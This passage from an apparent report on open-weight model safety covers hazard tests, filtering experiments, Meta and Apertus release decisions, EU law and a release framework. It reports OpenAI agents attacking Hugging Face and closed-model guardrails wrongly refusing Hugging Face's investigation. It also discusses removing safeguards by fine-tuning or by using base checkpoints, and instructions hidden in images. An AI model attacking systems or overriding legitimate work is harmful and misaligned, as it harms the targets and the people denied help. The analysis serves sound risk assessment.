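| Text-only filter | 27% | 44% |
| Filter covering images | 27% | 30% |

The important comparison is between 44% and 30%. The standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

This gives standard errors of 2.2 points for the 44% and 2.0 points for the 30%. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 3.0 points. The 14-point difference is more than four times that, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8 to 20 points, so chance variation in the questions is very unlikely to explain it.

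Since the models differ only in their filters, the 14 points measure knowledge in images that the text-only filter let through and the wider filter would have stopped. They don't mean that the text-only filter missed 14% of the figures. A model that knows a share *k* of the facts and guesses the rest will score *k* + 0.25 × (1 − *k*). With this rough correction for guessing, a score of 44% corresponds to knowing about 127 of the 500 facts, and 30% to about 33.

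The text-only filter lowered the score on facts from figures from 55% to 44%, probably because it removed some articles whose text mentioned yeast and dough, along with their figures. The wider filter did not remove all the information in figures. With that filter, the model scored 27% on facts from text, which is within the range expected from guessing, but 30% on facts from figures, which is about 2.6 standard errors above chance.

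The row for the unfiltered model is needed to interpret the others. If that model had scored only 26% on facts from figures, it would have learned almost nothing from them, and a low score from the filtered models would not show whether the filters worked. The developer should also test all three models on ordinary baking questions, in case the wider filter lowered scores by weakening the model overall.

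The standard error covers only the choice of questions. Two training runs on the same data can also produce somewhat different models, so the developer should train each version two or three times if it can afford to. Using small models is cheaper but may underestimate the effect of filtering, which was greater in larger models in both the text and the protein studies. Detecting small differences also takes more questions: about 1,250 per cell to distinguish a true score of 30% from one of 25% four times out of five.

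A developer who tested only facts found in text would see 27% for both filtered models and conclude that the filters worked equally well.

### Hazard tests that use images

WMDP has the same limitation. Its questions are multiple-choice text, so they don't test whether a model can read a scanned page, interpret a laboratory image or recall something that appeared only in a figure. They also test knowledge more than the ability to apply it.

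The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers some of what WMDP leaves out. It tests troubleshooting of complex laboratory protocols and includes images as well as text. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* reports that expert virologists with internet access average only 22.1%. The table compares Amazon's results with those in Meta's model card for Muse Glimmer, as copied by Unsloth, a company that distributes compressed versions of open models. The scores for Muse Spark, Meta's larger model, come from Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*.

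| Model | Weights | WMDP, biology | VCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova 1.0 Pro | Closed | 82% | 15% |
| Nova 2.0 Lite | Closed | 82% | 29% |
| Nova Premier | Closed | 84% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 84.8% | 33.7% |
| Muse Glimmer | Open | 86.5% | 37.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open | 85.9% | 43.5% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 89.1% | 48.0% |
| Muse Spark | Closed | 88.4% | 49.7% |

Amazon and Meta may have run the tests differently, so small gaps between their models mean little. But Amazon reported scores for both Nova 1.0 Pro and the newer Nova 2.0 Lite, and while their WMDP scores are about the same, Nova 2.0 Lite's VCT score is almost twice as high. A developer who relied on WMDP would have missed that improvement.

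The VCT scores don't show how much of the improvement came from reading images, because Amazon gives a single figure for the whole test. A developer could find out by asking each question twice, once with the image and once with an expert's written description of it. If the model did much better with the description, poor image reading would be limiting its score.

Amazon's test with pictures of chemical structures covers 105 chemicals that specialists classed as dangerous, safe or contested. For each chemical, the specialists wrote prompts to test the boundary between safe and unsafe requests, with accurate answers for the safe ones and criteria for refusing the dangerous ones. Nova 2.0 Lite's accuracy fell between those of Nova 1.0 Pro and Nova Premier, and Amazon reports that Lite handled dangerous requests more safely than Premier.

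This test suits a hosted model, for which a correct refusal counts as a success. For an open model, the developer would have to score refusals separately from the ability to recognise the chemical. The test also differs from reading a page, because the picture shows a structure and the model has to recall the facts about it. Neither the chemical test nor the VCT isolates facts that a model learned only from figures, so a developer still needs the matched-model experiment.

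Amazon supplemented the benchmarks with a study of what people could do with the model's help. An outside firm, Nemesys Insights, ran the study with nearly 800 participants and placed the model below Amazon's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But it also found that the model meaningfully improved the technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Amazon then strengthened its filters and monitoring. Neither change would affect downloaded copies, so the same finding should be a stronger reason not to release a model's weights.

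### Release decisions at Meta and Apertus

Meta released the weights of earlier models, but not those of Muse Spark when it launched the model in April 2026. Fortune (2026) described Muse Spark as mainly an in-house tool for the time being. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged the remaining risk acceptable for use within Meta AI, the company's own assistant. Because that assessment covers a service Meta controls, it doesn't establish whether the weights would have been safe to publish.

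On 10 August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with about 30 billion parameters that reads text and images. Its licence allows anyone to modify and redistribute it. A compressed version runs on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, so users don't need a hosting company that might monitor them.

According to Unsloth's copy of the model card, Muse Glimmer fell outside Meta's definition of "Frontier AI" because it was generally less capable than Muse Spark, but Meta assessed it anyway as a precaution. Meta rated the model's chemical and biological risk "moderate or lower", partly because its scores were similar to those of other open models of its size and below those of Kimi K3, a larger open model. Meta concluded that the release was unlikely to enable new threats. It inferred the cyber and loss-of-control ratings from Muse Spark's instead of measuring them separately.

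The comparison with existing models is reasonable, and the scores in the card support it. But the card reports no test after fine-tuning, although it cites a longer report on Muse Spark for the methods. For common uses, such as chatbots and questions about pictures, Meta tested Muse Glimmer with filters on its inputs and outputs, so those results don't apply to someone who runs the model without the filters.

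The WMDP score of 86.5% in biology also suggests that Muse Glimmer's training data was not filtered with the method O'Brien and colleagues tested, since their filtered models scored close to chance. Outsiders can't check this directly. NVIDIA (2026), which also hosts the model, lists the training data's size and collection method as undisclosed.

Meta has since opened a much larger model. In August, five days after launching Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model, Meta promised to release its weights, according to Futurum's *Meta Reopens Its Models*. The company released them on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the model has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time, and was built to be multimodal from the start.

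According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026), Meta gave the model extra safety training because people can modify open weights, and says the model passed release criteria drawn from the company's scaling framework. The extra training helps people who use the model as released, but its effect on modified versions depends on how much of it survives fine-tuning. The release also makes fine-tuning easier. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announces software support for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Tests of tampered versions should use the same tools, since attackers will have them too.

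Along with the finished Apertus 1.5 model, Xu and colleagues released the base models and checkpoints from the later stages of training. Researchers can use these to see what each stage changed, but anyone who wants a version without the final alignment training can download one instead of removing the safeguards. Testing only the finished model would therefore leave the other available versions untested. The team also carried out manual evaluations before release, in areas including weapons, offensive cybersecurity and instructions hidden in images or other non-text inputs.

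Users must accept a use policy to download Apertus. The system records their agreement and lets the developers send them updates. That helps if the developers find a fault, but a user can ignore the update or pass the old files to someone else.

### Legal duties in the European Union

TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* explains that Article 53 of the EU's AI Act exempts genuinely open-source models from certain documentation requirements, unless they pose a "systemic risk". Models that pose such a risk must meet all the requirements, whatever their licence. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

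The exemption covers technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, such as the one Google published for Gemma 4. These duties have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act doesn't specify which tests to use, so it doesn't explicitly require developers to test the model on page images as well as text. A voluntary code describes in more detail how to comply. Meta has refused to sign the code, but the Act still applies to the company.

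### From results to a decision

Open weights have benefits that a hosted service can't fully match. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that after OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used open models for part of its investigation because the guardrails on closed models wrongly classified its work as an attack. In a letter that month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, argued that open models help defenders find and repair weaknesses. Fortune (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg's case for openness is partly political, since he argues that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI.

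The main drawback of releasing weights is the loss of oversight. CBS News contrasts open models with Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, found accounts using it in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic could ban those accounts and use what it had learned to improve its safeguards. The developer of a downloaded model would probably never have known about such use.

A mistaken release is also much harder to undo than a mistaken delay. If a developer waits three months for better tests and finds nothing, users lose three months of access, but if it finds a serious gap after release, it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. This favours waiting when the results are unclear, though less strongly if an equally capable open model already exists, because waiting would then withhold little from an attacker.

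OpenAI used that comparison for gpt-oss and concluded from its worst-case tests that the release would not add substantially to the danger from existing models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, consider this approach sensible but object that it relies on a changing baseline and a company's internal rules, with no outside oversight. For example, the comparison might have counted against opening Muse Spark in April, but it would have been easier to pass by August, when the open Kimi K3 had scored within two points of Muse Spark on the VCT.

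Comparing each new model with the best existing open model can also let risk build up gradually. If each developer accepts a model that scores up to three points higher on a hazard test than the best existing open model, the highest score could rise by 30 points after ten releases. A developer therefore also needs a fixed limit, preferably chosen before it sees the results, and someone outside the product team should be able to enforce it. According to Futurum, Zuckerberg's August letter gives Meta's independent board authority over the safety criteria for releases. This could help if the board can also stop a release that fails them.

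| Test results | Decision |
|---|---|
| Closed-book scores near chance for text and figures; costly to restore by tampering; help with pages similar to existing open models | Release the weights, with a tested guard for companies that host the model |
| Unclear results, or clearly better help with restricted pages than existing open models give | Staged access |
| A problem confined to one subject, input type or model size | A narrower model |
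| A tampered copy gives substantial new help towards severe harm | No release of the weights |

Staged access usually starts with a hosted service, where the developer can monitor use and withdraw the model. Selected researchers might then test the weights on machines the developer controls, before a public release. Each stage only delays the release unless some result would stop it. The download form for Apertus isn't staging in this sense, because anyone who accepts the policy gets the weights immediately. Meta's sequence of a closed model in April, a small open one in August and a large open one in October comes closer. Its value as a safety measure depends on whether the company used what it learned at each step.

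A narrower model could be smaller, trained on less material or unable to accept images. Meta publishes Muse Glimmer's image encoder as a separate file, so a developer with a similar design could leave that file out. This would hinder people who want to upload pages, at least until someone attached another encoder. To remove facts the language model had already learned from images, the developer would still have to filter the figures and train again.

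In the yeast experiment, the model with the text-only filter is not ready for release if the strains stand for seriously hazardous knowledge. It learned roughly a quarter of the facts found only in figures, and the wider filter used for the third model would remove most of them. The third model still seems to have learned roughly 33 such facts. Before going further, the developer should find out which ones, since 33 scattered rising times matter less than a complete set for one recipe. If they are scattered, the decision depends on the tampering tests. The developer should require a comfortable margin in those tests, because fine-tuning methods will improve after the release while the safeguards in the published weights stay the same.
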